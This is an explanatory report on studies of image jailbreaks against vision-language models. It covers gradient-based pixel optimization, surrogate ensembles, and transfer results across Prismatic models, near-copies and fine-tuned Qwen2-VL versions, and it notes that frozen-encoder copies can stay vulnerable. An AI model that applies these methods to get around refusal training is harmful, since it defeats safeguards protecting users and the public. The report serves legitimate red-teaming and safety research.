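# Large-scale studies finding little transfer of image jailbreaks between vision-language models

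## What is an image jailbreak, and why was it expected to transfer?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, and an image jailbreak is an image optimized to make a VLM comply anyway. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested such images on more than 40 VLMs with public weights. The images worked on the models used to optimize them, but almost never on other models unless the two were nearly identical. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reported the same result for VLMs of a different design.

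Most of what researchers knew in early 2024 suggested that image jailbreaks would transfer between vision-language models (VLMs). The reasons involve how a VLM processes an image and how an attacker can exploit that.

### From image to answer

Most open VLMs of the period were adapter-based, meaning that a small network connected a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) built several dozen such models, including most of the ones Schaeffer and colleagues later tested. The paper describes how these models process an image in three steps.

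The vision backbone (the image encoder) divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. The usual choice is CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. The projector then converts each of these vectors into the format of the language model's own word embeddings, the vectors that stand for pieces of text. Finally the language backbone receives the converted vectors alongside the embeddings of the user's text and writes its answer. In symbols:

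answer = LM( [ F(V(image)) ; embed(prompt) ] )

Here V is the vision backbone, F the projector and LM the language backbone. The language backbone receives an image as several hundred extra "words", which don't have to match any word in its vocabulary.

Developers commonly train a VLM in two stages. They first train the projector alone, with everything else frozen, and then train the projector and the language backbone together. Karamcheti and colleagues found that skipping the first stage did not hurt performance and cut training costs by 20 to 25%. They also found that training the vision encoder, which usually stays frozen in both stages, made the models markedly worse. Two VLMs built on the same frozen encoder process an image identically until it reaches the projector, so an attacker could reasonably hope that an image that jailbreaks one would also jailbreak the other.

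Developers of an early-fusion model train one network on images and text together from the start, rather than adding image input to an existing language model. Both images and text are converted into tokens from a single shared set. In Chameleon, the family of early-fusion models that Rando and colleagues attacked, a separate encoder turns the image into 1,024 vectors. It then replaces each vector with a token from a fixed list, much as one rounds a number to the nearest integer, and passes only the tokens to the model.

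### Steering the answer with gradients

When developers train a VLM, they give it an image, a prompt and the answer they want, and adjust its weights to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. An attacker who has the weights can use the same loss, with a compliant reply to a harmful request as the wanted answer. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels to reduce the loss.

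The tool for this is the gradient, which gives, for every pixel at once, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker moves each pixel a little the opposite way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Rando and colleagues write the step as

image(t+1) = image(t) − α · sign(∂L/∂image)

where L is the loss and α sets how far each pixel moves. They placed no limit on how distorted the picture could become, since a user attacking a chatbot has no need to hide anything from it. Attackers often aim only at the opening words of the reply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model which begins with harmful output goes on producing it with no further push.

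Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be adjusted slightly, as pixels can, so an attacker has to search among whole-token substitutions. Carlini and colleagues ran two of the text attacks then available against Vicuna, an open chatbot, and neither produced the toxic output they wanted in more than 8% of trials. The low success rate reflected weak search more than a strong model, since elsewhere in the paper they used brute force to find working inputs that the same kinds of attack had missed. Early-fusion models make images harder to optimize too, because the rounding step has no usable gradient. Rando and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the rounding smoothly and computed gradients through that network instead. They estimated that optimizing an image this way still took about a third of the computation of a comparable text attack.

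Optimizing an image with gradients requires the model's weights. Users of closed models such as GPT-4 can only send inputs and read outputs, which isn't enough to compute a gradient. An attacker can still query a closed model repeatedly and adjust the image by trial and error. It takes less effort to optimize the image on a surrogate model, whose weights the attacker has, and then send the finished image to the target model, hoping it works there too. The attack transfers if the target then does what the attacker wants more often than it would without the attack.

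Attackers have long had a standard way of improving the odds, which is to optimize one input against several surrogates at once, an ensemble. For images, Schaeffer and colleagues add up the loss over every model in the ensemble and every harmful request in the training set:

L(image) = − Σ(models) Σ(requests) log p(wanted answer | request, image)

The reasoning is that an image which must work on many models at once cannot depend on the peculiarities of any one of them, so it should be more likely to work on a model outside that set.

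### Universality is not transfer

In that formula, the sum over requests is meant to produce universality, meaning that one image works for many different harmful requests to the same model, while the sum over models is meant to produce transfer. An image can have either property without the other. For example, suppose an attacker optimizes an image on model A and then tries it on model B.

| Harmful request | Model A (surrogate), with the image | Model B (target), with the image | Model B, without the image |
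|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | complies | refuses | refuses |
| Request 2 | complies | refuses | refuses |
| Request 3 | complies | complies | complies |

The image is universal on model A but does not transfer to model B. Model B's attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests it answers, is one in three, the same as its no-attack baseline, because it answers request 3 even without the image (last column). Conversely, an image that got both models to answer request 1, but no other request they would normally refuse, would transfer without being universal.

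Rando and colleagues found that their images could jailbreak one model on many new requests but failed on other models. They optimized a single image over a handful of training requests, and a Chameleon model then gave unsafe answers to 72.5% of 80 requests not used in the optimization, compared with 2.5% with no attack. They measured this using the smooth approximation in place of the real image tokenizer.

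People confuse universality with transfer partly because early studies found them together. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a single faint pattern that made an image classifier mislabel most natural photographs and also worked well across different classifiers. Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined a universal attack as one that uses the same input every time, and noted that such attacks often transfer between models. Universal image jailbreaks for VLMs, however, have shown little transfer.

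### Why transfer looked likely in 2024

Schaeffer and colleagues give three earlier findings as reasons to take the threat seriously: images could steer open VLMs, adversarial images transferred between classifiers, and text jailbreaks transferred between chatbots. The first shows that image jailbreaks exist, while the other two show transfer in other kinds of system, so the expectation that image jailbreaks would transfer between VLMs rested on analogy.

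In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that, with access to the weights, they could easily find images that made open VLMs produce text their training discouraged. They counted an attack as a success if the output contained a chosen toxic word, which is a lower bar than useful help with a crime. Over the following year, several groups developed similar image attacks, and the few that tried their images on other VLMs reported mixed results.

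Image classifiers provided an older and broader precedent. A classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, and since the mid-2010s researchers had been fooling classifiers they could not inspect with pictures optimized on ones they could. Without refinements, these attacks can transfer poorly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred of them and ran them under common conditions, usually with a classifier called ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The basic iterative attack, which is similar to the pixel-by-pixel procedure above, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images. It fooled VGG-16, a network of the same broad type, on 36.5%, and ViT, which has a quite different architecture, on 7.5%. OPS, the best newer method in the part of the benchmark covering transformed inputs, applies random transformations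 to the image and random perturbations to the surrogate during optimization. It fooled ViT on 90.6% of images and averaged 91.2% over thirteen models and defenses, including the surrogate.

So attacks transfer well between classifiers in 2026 because people spent years engineering them to. Those rates also come from untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. A jailbreak has to produce a particular sort of answer, which is closer to forcing a classifier to pick one chosen wrong label. Jailbreakers do have one advantage, though, because attacks on classifiers have to keep their changes too faint for a person to notice, and Rando and colleagues set no such limit.

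The third finding was the one that worried people, because it concerned jailbreaks and they worked on commercial products. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding a short, mostly nonsensical suffix that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Because text is discrete, GCG uses gradients only to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on 25 harmful requests, using versions of two open chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco, as surrogates. They then tested the suffixes on closed models with 388 other requests.

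| Target model (2023 versions) | ASR with no attack | ASR with one suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | ASR when any of several suffixes counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The often-quoted high figures come from the last column, which uses a more generous test: the attacker tries up to four suffixes on each request and needs only one to work. (Zou and colleagues call this an ensemble too, but it combines suffixes, not surrogate models.) Even the rates in the middle column are remarkable for text optimized on small open models. Zou and colleagues themselves gave a reason for caution. Their attack did best on GPT-3.5, and Vicuna is in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5 because its developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Work on image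 classifiers had already established that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copies than between independent models.

In April 2024, before transferable image jailbreaks had been tested at scale, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) questioned more directly whether adversarial suffixes transfer. Meade and colleagues re-created the surrogate ensembles of Zou and colleagues and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They measured the increase in ASR over the no-attack baseline on the same requests used in the optimization, which should favor the attack. The suffixes transferred to some models that had been trained to refuse through example answers alone. They mostly failed on models trained for safety with human or automated preferences between better and worse answers, and the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat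 and two other such models. Suffixes optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

The "universal" in their title means "works on every model", which this report calls transfer. On the models trained with example answers alone, the suffixes came closer to being universal in the narrower sense, since most also worked for new kinds of harmful request. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 that Zou and colleagues had reported, but saw little to GPT-4. They did not say that Zou and colleagues were wrong, and they said explicitly that there might be transferable suffixes that GCG does not reliably find.

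Their result is harder to apply to images because some of their suffixes barely worked even on the models they were optimized on. Two of the three suffixes optimized jointly on both Llama 2 models got no harmful answers from either, and a suffix that fails on its own surrogates is weak evidence about transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, broke every surrogate they attacked with images, so weak optimization on the surrogate does not explain why an image fails on a target.

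Later work on text falls between the two papers. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models and found that transfer between models occurs but depends on the model, the request and the suffix. It also depends on the direction of transfer. Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama.

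## How did the largest study test transfer, and what did it find?

Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images against 30 open VLMs one at a time, and then against three groups of eight. Each image jailbroke every model they had optimized it on and failed on all the others. The study first appeared in July 2024 as *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published it in 2025 as *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Badly chosen models or a scoring method that misses successes could also produce this many failures, so the details of the design matter.

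### The models

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite that Karamcheti and colleagues built to find out which design choices make a good VLM. Prismatic models share the same overall design and training code, and Karamcheti and colleagues also fixed the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Most of their experiments change one choice at a time from a single base model, a reproduction of the popular open VLM LLaVA 1.5. Two Prismatic models can therefore differ only in their vision backbone. If an image transferred from model A to model B but not to model C, and the models came from unrelated developers, the result would be hard to interpret because B and C would probably differ in image encoder, language model, training data and code all at once.

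Schaeffer and colleagues also chose the Prismatic models for practical reasons. They found it easy to adapt the Prismatic code to compute gradients with respect to an image's pixels, which would have taken much more work with other VLMs. They also used the code to train 18 new models, because the original suite relied heavily on older language models such as Vicuna and Llama 2.

The 18 new models cover every pairing of six language backbones with three vision backbones. The language backbones have 2 to 8 billion parameters and are Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct, Mistral Instruct, Phi 3 Instruct and two sizes of Gemma Instruct. The vision backbones are CLIP, a similar encoder called SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Each model shares its language backbone with two others, its vision backbone with five, and neither with the remaining ten.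 This design should show whether sharing a vision backbone is enough to make an image jailbreak transfer.

All six of these language models had gone through safety training before they became part of a VLM, unlike Vicuna and the base version of Llama 2, which many of the older Prismatic models use. None of the Prismatic models received dedicated safety training after gaining image input. The closest thing in the standard Prismatic data, according to Karamcheti and colleagues, was a set of 40,000 text-only conversations with ChatGPT, many of which show it refusing unsafe requests. Turning a language model into a VLM also tends to weaken the refusals it learned earlier. The models in the study were therefore fairly weakly defended, so strong defenses can't explain why the images did not transfer.

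Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models individually, including 14 of the 18 new ones and two from outside Prismatic (DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat). None of the 30 uses Phi 3, possibly because of a configuration that Schaeffer describes as broken in the notes to the study's code. The full count of more than 40 also includes near-identical variants of one model, which the team trained or borrowed for a separate set of experiments.

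### The requests and the wanted answers

Schaeffer and colleagues used three sets of harmful requests paired with wanted answers, and held back a fifth of each for testing.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Test pairs | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 416 | 104 | "Sure", then the request restated |
| Anthropic red-teaming data, modified | 416 | 104 | A short reply that goes along with the request |
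| Generated | 48,000 | 12,000 | A full answer, selected for harmfulness |

Zou and colleagues used AdvBench to optimize their transferable text suffixes, so using it here removes one possible reason for the text and image results to differ. Its target responses only agree to help and contain no harmful information, on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to provide the help.

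The second dataset comes from sessions in which people tried to provoke an Anthropic chatbot into harmful replies. Schaeffer and colleagues edited the prompt-reply pairs by hand so that the replies comply with the prompts, then cut the dataset to the size of AdvBench. Because the two datasets are the same size, any difference in their results would have to come from the content of the pairs.

They made the third dataset with language models. Starting from a list of 51 harmful topics, they had Claude 3 Opus write 100 subtopics for each and 20 requests for each subtopic, or up to 102,000 requests. Claude consistently refused to write the answers, so they used Llama 3 Instruct, whose safety training they found fairly easy to get around, to write 20 candidate answers per request. Claude picked the most harmful answer to each request and rated it from 1 to 5. They discarded everything below 5,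 which removed between 20% and 70% of the pairs depending on the topic. Finally, they searched the remaining answers for warnings and disclaimers and deleted them. The resulting dataset is large but uneven, with 1,643 pairs on kidnapping and 51 on academic dishonesty.

An image optimized on AdvBench might do little more than make one model very likely to say "Sure", and such a narrow effect might well fail to transfer to other models. The generated answers are varied and full-length, so an image optimized on them has to make a model likely to produce a wide range of harmful text. If AdvBench's narrowness had prevented transfer, images optimized on the generated data should have transferred better.

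### The loss

Schaeffer and colleagues minimize the loss given in the previous section, which adds up over surrogates and requests. Because a VLM writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor per token, and the logarithm turns that product into a third sum:

L(image) = − Σ(m) Σ(n) Σ(t) log p_m( token_t of answer_n | request_n, image, earlier tokens )

Here m indexes the surrogate models, n the request-answer pairs in the training data, and t the tokens of the wanted answer. The probability that surrogate m assigns to each token is p_m.

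The sum over m has one term per surrogate. With eight surrogates, the logarithm makes it hard to lower the loss much by raising the probability of the wanted answer only on models where it is already high. Suppose there is a single request and two surrogates, which give the wanted answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. They contribute 0.11 and 4.61 to the loss. Raising the first probability to 1.0 would lower the loss by 0.11, while raising the second to just 0.1 would lower it by 2.30. The largest reductions come from the surrogates least likely to give the wanted answer, so the total is low only when the image jailbreaks every surrogate.

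The formula doesn't include any target model, so the optimization produces transfer only if whatever lowers the loss on the surrogates also happens to work on other models.

Each image was 512 by 512 pixels. Some optimization runs started from random noise and others from an ordinary photograph, in case the starting point affected the kind of pattern produced.

### Scoring the answers

Schaeffer and colleagues report two measures of success. The simpler is cross-entropy, the same loss computed on the test pairs. It is quick to calculate and needs no judge, but it measures only how likely the model is to give the exact target answer. An attack that gets equally harmful help in different words therefore looks like a failure.

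The other measure is based on the answers a model writes. Schaeffer and colleagues sampled answers from each VLM and had LlamaGuard 2, the HarmBench classifier and Claude 3 Opus judge them. The first two are smaller models made specifically for classifying harmful content, but their verdicts often disagreed with the researchers' own reading of the answers, so the researchers kept only Claude.

Following a rubric, Claude described how harmful and how helpful each answer was, and then rated it from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone trying to do harm). Schaeffer and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and called the result the harmful-yet-helpful score:

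score = (mean rating − 1) / 4

The score measures average harmfulness, not attack success rate, although the paper often writes it as a percentage. For example, a mean rating of 2.2 gives a score of (2.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.3, but this does not mean the model complied with 30% of the requests. The mean is 2.2 if 30 answers out of 100 earn a 5 and the other 70 earn a 1, but also if 80 earn a 2 and 20 earn a 3, in which case the model never gave seriously harmful help.

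The rubric sensibly gives a low rating to an image that turns a model's output into nonsense, since nonsense helps nobody. But Schaeffer and colleagues don't report how often Claude agreed with people, so readers must trust their claim that Claude was better than the other two judges. The evaluation on the generated dataset is also somewhat circular, because Claude selected the answers that served as the goal and then graded the results. Neither problem threatens the main finding much. Under the same judge, scores rose sharply on the surrogates but stayed flat on the targets, and a merely unreliable judge would weaken that contrast rather than create it. Cross-entropy, which involves no judge, shows the same pattern in the ensemble experiments.

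With no attack, the VLMs in the study already had a success rate of roughly 25%, and randomness in sampling alone moved the results for many of them by about 10 percentage points in either direction. An increase from 25% to 33% in a target's success rate under attack would therefore be weak evidence of transfer.

### Thirty surrogates, one at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images for each of the 30 surrogates and then tried them on the other models. The same 30 models served as targets, which allows up to 870 pairings of a surrogate with a different target.

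They plotted each pairing as a point. Its horizontal position is the target's baseline score, measured with the starting image before any optimization, and its vertical position is the target's score with the optimized image. A point on the diagonal means the optimization did not change the target's score.

In the first version of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues describe a plot in which the surrogates' points lie well above the diagonal and the targets' points lie along it. The attack jailbroke every surrogate in fewer than 500 optimization steps. The images also worked on test requests that were not used in the optimization, so they are universal in the sense of the previous section. Safety training of the language backbone made no noticeable difference to how long the attack took, so whatever remained of that training gave little protection against an attacker who has the weights.

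Schaeffer and colleagues varied everything the suite allowed. The images failed to transfer to targets that shared either the surrogate's vision backbone or its language backbone. They also failed whether or not the language backbone had been safety-trained, whichever dataset supplied the requests, and whether the image began as noise or as a photograph.

Six pairs of models on the list are even more alike, though the paper does not single them out. The models in each pair have the same vision backbone and the same language backbone. Llama 2 7B with CLIP, for example, has a standard version and one labeled "control". Karamcheti and colleagues use that kind of label for a model trained on exactly the same data, and with the same training budget, as LLaVA 1.5, while their standard models got more data and more training. Since no image transferred to any model other than its surrogate, sharing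 both large pretrained parts was evidently not enough for images to transfer within these pairs.

The paper's main text reports "no transfer" to any other model, whereas the captions say "little-to-no". Schaeffer and colleagues plot the result without giving an average change or a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether a few images slightly affected a few targets. A general effect of any size is much less likely, because noise of 10 points in a single pairing largely averages out over hundreds of pairings, and a widespread tendency to transfer would have lifted the points as a group off the diagonal.

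### Three ensembles of eight

Attacking several surrogate models at once had helped transfer with image classifiers and text suffixes, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried it next. They optimized one image against each of three ensembles of eight VLMs. The first version of the paper lists the models in each ensemble, but later versions don't.

| Ensemble | Vision backbones | Language backbones |
|---|---|---|
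| All CLIP | CLIP in all eight models | Vicuna, Llama 2 (two versions of the VLM), Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3, Mistral, two sizes of Gemma |
| CLIP and DINOv2+SigLIP | Both kinds | Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3, Gemma |
| CLIP and SigLIP | Both kinds | Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3, two sizes of Gemma |

(The published list for the middle ensemble names one Gemma model twice, so its exact membership is uncertain.)

Each image jailbroke every model in its ensemble on held-out AdvBench requests, but no model outside it. The most telling result came from the all-CLIP ensemble, whose image was optimized against eight VLMs that paired CLIP with different language models. Three of the outside models also used CLIP, so they began processing the image in exactly the same way. Their 13-billion-parameter language backbones came from the same families as those of some smaller ensemble members. The image still failed to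 jailbreak any of the three.

Schaeffer and colleagues also report that optimizing an image to jailbreak eight models at once took about as many steps as optimizing one for a single model, and ended at about the same loss. If the eight models had required conflicting changes to the image, the optimization should have taken longer or ended at a higher loss. One possible explanation, which they favor, is that an image has so many adjustable pixels that eight models barely constrain it.

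Optimizing the images for longer did not make them transfer either. The images jailbroke the surrogate models within 500 steps, but Schaeffer and colleagues continued for 50,000 steps, and the images still failed on other models. The researchers also tracked scores on the target models throughout the runs and found no sign of transfer gradually increasing.

Images optimized on eight surrogate models failed to transfer just as thoroughly as images optimized on one, which complicates a common explanation for poor transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to images that overfit a single surrogate. Overfitting may well be the cause, but it cannot depend on using only one surrogate.

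Attacking an ensemble of eight VLMs also takes eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, because the code needs a separate one for each VLM, according to Schaeffer. This helps explain why the study attacked only three ensembles of that size and none larger.

### The floor effect

Schaeffer and colleagues state in their abstract that transfer "is not affected by" whether the surrogate and the target have matching backbones. The experiments with diverse models support the narrower claim that matching backbones were not enough to make these images transfer. The experiments don't show whether a matching backbone brings an image closer to jailbreaking the target.

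Statisticians call this a floor effect. If an exam is so hard that everyone in two classes scores zero, the results cannot show which class knows more. Here, nearly every pairing of surrogate and target shows zero improvement, whatever the two models have in common. If an image transferred only to targets with both the same vision backbone and a nearly identical projector, pairs that shared only the backbone would fail, as would pairs that shared nothing. The data would then not show that sharing a backbone matters.

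Increases in very small probabilities would go undetected in the same way. If sharing a vision backbone made a target 100 times more likely to answer a request it would normally refuse, raising the chance from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the expected number of additional harmful answers over AdvBench's 104 test requests would still be only about 0.01. That is too small to detect, especially with sampling noise of 10 points.

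Cross-entropy is better for detecting such differences, since the probability of the wanted answer can rise well before the model gives it. But the paper's model-by-model comparisons use Claude's ratings, which change only when the written answers do.

The study also cannot show whether safety training helps block transferred images, because they failed whether or not the target's language backbone had any. Nor does it show that adding surrogates is useless, since going from one surrogate to eight might have brought the images closer to working on other models, but not close enough.

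To find out which shared parts matter, researchers must start with pairs of models between which images sometimes transfer, then change one thing about them. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs only among models that were almost copies of each other.

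## How alike must two models be before an image transfers?

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for transfer among nine nearly identical VLMs. All nine join the CLIP encoder to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and their projectors began training with the same random weights. The reference model trained in a single stage for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the 665,000 instruction examples used for LLaVA 1.5. The other eight each differ from it in one way: three had extra training data, four trained for longer, and one had a separate first stage for its projector.

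The researchers optimized an image on the reference model and tried it on the others.

| How the target differs from the surrogate | Baseline score | Score with the image | Share of the surrogate's gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training data (three models) | about 15% | 40–60% | 34–62% |
| Two further epochs of training | about 30% | about 40% | 17% |
| Separate first stage for the projector | not stated | no transfer | none |

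The last column is not in the paper. It follows from the harmful-yet-helpful scores in the text:

share = (target with image − baseline) / (surrogate with image − baseline)

The surrogate's score with the image was about 87.5% in both cases. For the models with extra data, the share runs from (40 − 15) / (87.5 − 15) = 0.34 to (60 − 15) / (87.5 − 15) = 0.62. For the longest-trained model, it is (40 − 30) / (87.5 − 30) = 0.17. These calculations assume that the surrogate's baseline was close to the target's, which is reasonable for models this alike.

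### Extra training data

The three targets in the first row were trained on all of the surrogate's data plus one or both of two further datasets. One contains examples that GPT-4V wrote about photographs, and the other adds more varied pictures, such as charts, scientific diagrams and news pages. On Claude's five-point scale, the image raised these targets' average rating from about 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4, while the surrogate reached 4.5. This is real transfer, because a rise of 25 to 45 percentage points is well beyond the 10 that sampling noise can produce.

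The transfer is also incomplete. The image made the three target models' answers more harmful, but cross-entropy fell only slightly, meaning that the exact answers the attack sought did not become much more likely. Presumably the harmful answers were worded differently.

### A different start for the projector

The single failure came on the model trained in two stages. Its projector first trained alone, on 558,000 captioned images, and only then together with the language backbone on the instruction data. The other eight models went straight to joint training with a random projector. With F for the projector and LM for the language backbone:

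one-stage: (F₀, LM₀) → joint training on instructions

two-stage: F₀ → F₁ on captions, then (F₁, LM₀) → joint training on instructions

The language backbone starts joint training with the weights LM₀ in both one-stage and two-stage models, because the caption stage doesn't change its weights. Only the projector differs, so a two-stage model is in effect a one-stage model with a different projector initialization, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. That difference was enough to stop the image from working at all. They conclude that the way the vision backbone's output enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

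The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one two-stage model, with transfer tested in only one direction. The caption stage also exposes the projector to half a million extra images, so the two models differ in training data as well as in starting point. The extra data is unlikely to be the cause, because in the other experiment extra data weakened transfer without eliminating it, though captions differ from instructions as training data. A pair of one-stage models with identical data and different random projectors would settle the question, but the nine models include no such pair.

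### Further training of the same model

For the remaining comparison, the researchers attacked the model after one epoch of training and tried the resulting image on its later checkpoints (saved versions), at 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. Transfer weakened steadily with further training. It was strongest at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs and weaker at 2, and by 3 epochs the score was about 40%, against a baseline of about 30%.

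That last 10-point gain is no larger than the noise the researchers saw without any attack, so the image may have had no effect on the final checkpoint. The 17% estimate also depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline had been 15%, as it was for the models with extra data, the same 40% score would give a share of 34%.

Karamcheti and colleagues found that one epoch leaves these models badly undertrained, with performance improving until about two epochs and then leveling off. The surrogate was therefore still changing a good deal when the image was optimized on it, which is a reason to expect the attack to fade quickly with further training. An image optimized on a model whose performance had leveled off might remain effective for longer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

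The image partly succeeded on the 3-epoch model, which is a direct continuation of the surrogate. It worked better, though still only partly, on the models with extra data, even though they were trained separately from the same starting weights, on all of the surrogate's data and more. How closely two models are related by training is therefore a poor guide to whether an image will transfer between them.

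These results may also explain why images failed to transfer within the six pairs from the previous section that share both pretrained parts. The models in each pair differ in both data and training time. Either difference weakens transfer, and the two together may prevent it.

### Ensembles of near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues then picked one of the nine models as the target and optimized an image on one, two or all eight of the others. For ensembles of two, they chose the models closest to the target. For example, if the target was trained on only one of the two additional datasets, they used the model trained on neither and the model trained on both.

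For every target except the two-stage model, transfer improved markedly from one surrogate to two and again from two to eight. With eight surrogates, the scores came close to the ceiling. The pairs already contained the target's nearest relatives, so the larger ensembles could only add more distant ones, yet the image still improved. Using more surrogates evidently helps, provided that they resemble the target, since eight surrogates with assorted backbones had produced no transfer to outside models.

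Even images optimized against the ensemble of eight models failed to jailbreak the two-stage model. All eight had gone through one-stage training, so they varied in training data and training time but not in how the projector was initialized. An ensemble seems to help an image transfer only across the kinds of difference found among its members.

### What "highly similar" can mean

Schaeffer and colleagues call the models in this pool "highly similar" but acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the phrase. Without one, the finding risks becoming circular. If the only test of high similarity is that images transfer, then it is true by definition that images transfer between highly similar models.

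Two models could be called alike if they have the same components, the same starting weights and nearly the same training. This definition is easy to apply when the training details are public, but the two-stage model meets it about as well as the others do, and no image transferred to it. The distance between two models' weights is a more exact measure. It would also fit the way transfer weakens across checkpoints, since more training generally moves the weights further. But it treats all weights alike, and the failure on the two-stage model suggests that a change in the projector can matter more than a change elsewhere. A third option is to compare the vectors that two models compute from the same picture. This is closest to what an attack depends on, but an attacker can't compute it for a target whose weights are secret.

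An attacker often knows only the recipe used to build a model. That helps in choosing which targets to try, but it is a poor predictor of whether an attack on any one of them will succeed.

### Fine-tuned copies of open models

Few attackers will have eight near-copies of a closed model such as GPT-4. A more realistic target is a private model that a company has made by fine-tuning an open VLM (training it further on its own data). The attacker then has the base model, which is closely related to the target. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes the same situation for text-only models, and treats attacks built on the public source model as the most relevant kind when the attacker can't access the fine-tuned model.

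Such an attacker could also build an ensemble. Karamcheti and colleagues report that training one of their 7-billion-parameter VLMs from its pretrained parts takes under nine hours on eight GPUs, and fine-tuning a finished model on a small dataset should take less time. Copies made from the released weights would start with the same projector, which avoids the problem that made the attack on the two-stage model fail.

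In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative jailbreak experiment on this case. They started from Qwen2-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, and made four versions by retraining different parts of it on about 3,900 examples meant to strengthen its refusals. They then tested images optimized on the original model against these versions. Their own method adds fresh random noise to the vision backbone's weights at every optimization step, so that the image has to work on many slightly different encoders. It also adds a text instruction on how the model should begin its reply. The table gives attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model. The ranges for ordinary images cover four limits on how far the attack could distort the picture.

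| Parts retrained for safety | Text instruction alone | Ordinary optimized image | Noise method plus text instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the surrogate itself) | 15.0% | 85–99% | 99.7% |
| Language backbone | 2.3% | 41–71% | 93.1% |
| Language backbone and projector | 1.5% | 43–65% | 92.6% |
| Language backbone and vision backbone | 1.9% | 0% | 89.2% |
| All three | 1.9% | 0% | 86.5% |

Ordinary images kept roughly half to three-quarters of their success when the vision backbone stayed frozen, and lost all of it when the backbone changed. The smaller, 2-billion-parameter model showed the same split, with 24–52% when the backbone was frozen and 0% when it changed. Retraining the projector made little difference. This is consistent with the failure on the two-stage model, because the projector here started from the surrogate's finished weights, whereas the two-stage model's projector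 had diverged from the surrogate's before joint training began.

The nine models of Schaeffer and colleagues all used the same vision backbone, so the Qwen2-VL result adds new evidence about which differences matter. It also matters in practice, because many developers leave the encoder frozen, as the first section explained, and a private copy made that way could be open to ordinary image jailbreaks.

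The high rates in the last column should be read with caution. Wang, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply opens with the wanted agreeing phrase and contains no refusal keyword, and their text instruction asks for that phrase. The instruction alone achieves almost nothing on the safety-tuned copies, so the image clearly contributes, but the image alone doesn't achieve much. On the fully retrained copy, the rate fell from 86.5% to 17.7% without the instruction and to 1.9% without the noise. Most of the reported success therefore depends on using the image and text together. The 50 requests used to optimize the image and the 520 test requests all came from AdvBench, so the test probably included some requests used in optimization.

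A separate test did isolate the image's effect. The researchers gave the fully retrained copy the openings of 1,225 texts chosen to elicit toxic language, with no added instruction. One automatic classifier flagged 15% of the continuations with no attack, 8–11% with ordinary images and 58% with the noise-trained image. This is convincing evidence that the image still made abusive language more likely after the retraining. The first half of the optimization had directly targeted abusive language, however, and producing it is different from giving useful help with a crime.

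Fine-tuning can also make an image appear to transfer by weakening the model's refusals. When the researchers retrained only the language backbone, on 205,000 general-purpose examples with no special safety content, the copy failed to refuse 45% of harmful requests without any attack, compared with 0.4% for the original model. With ordinary images, the copy's rate rose to 76–91%, but only 4–35% of replies opened with the wanted phrase. A study that counted every non-refusal as a success and didn't measure the baseline would have reported excellent transfer.

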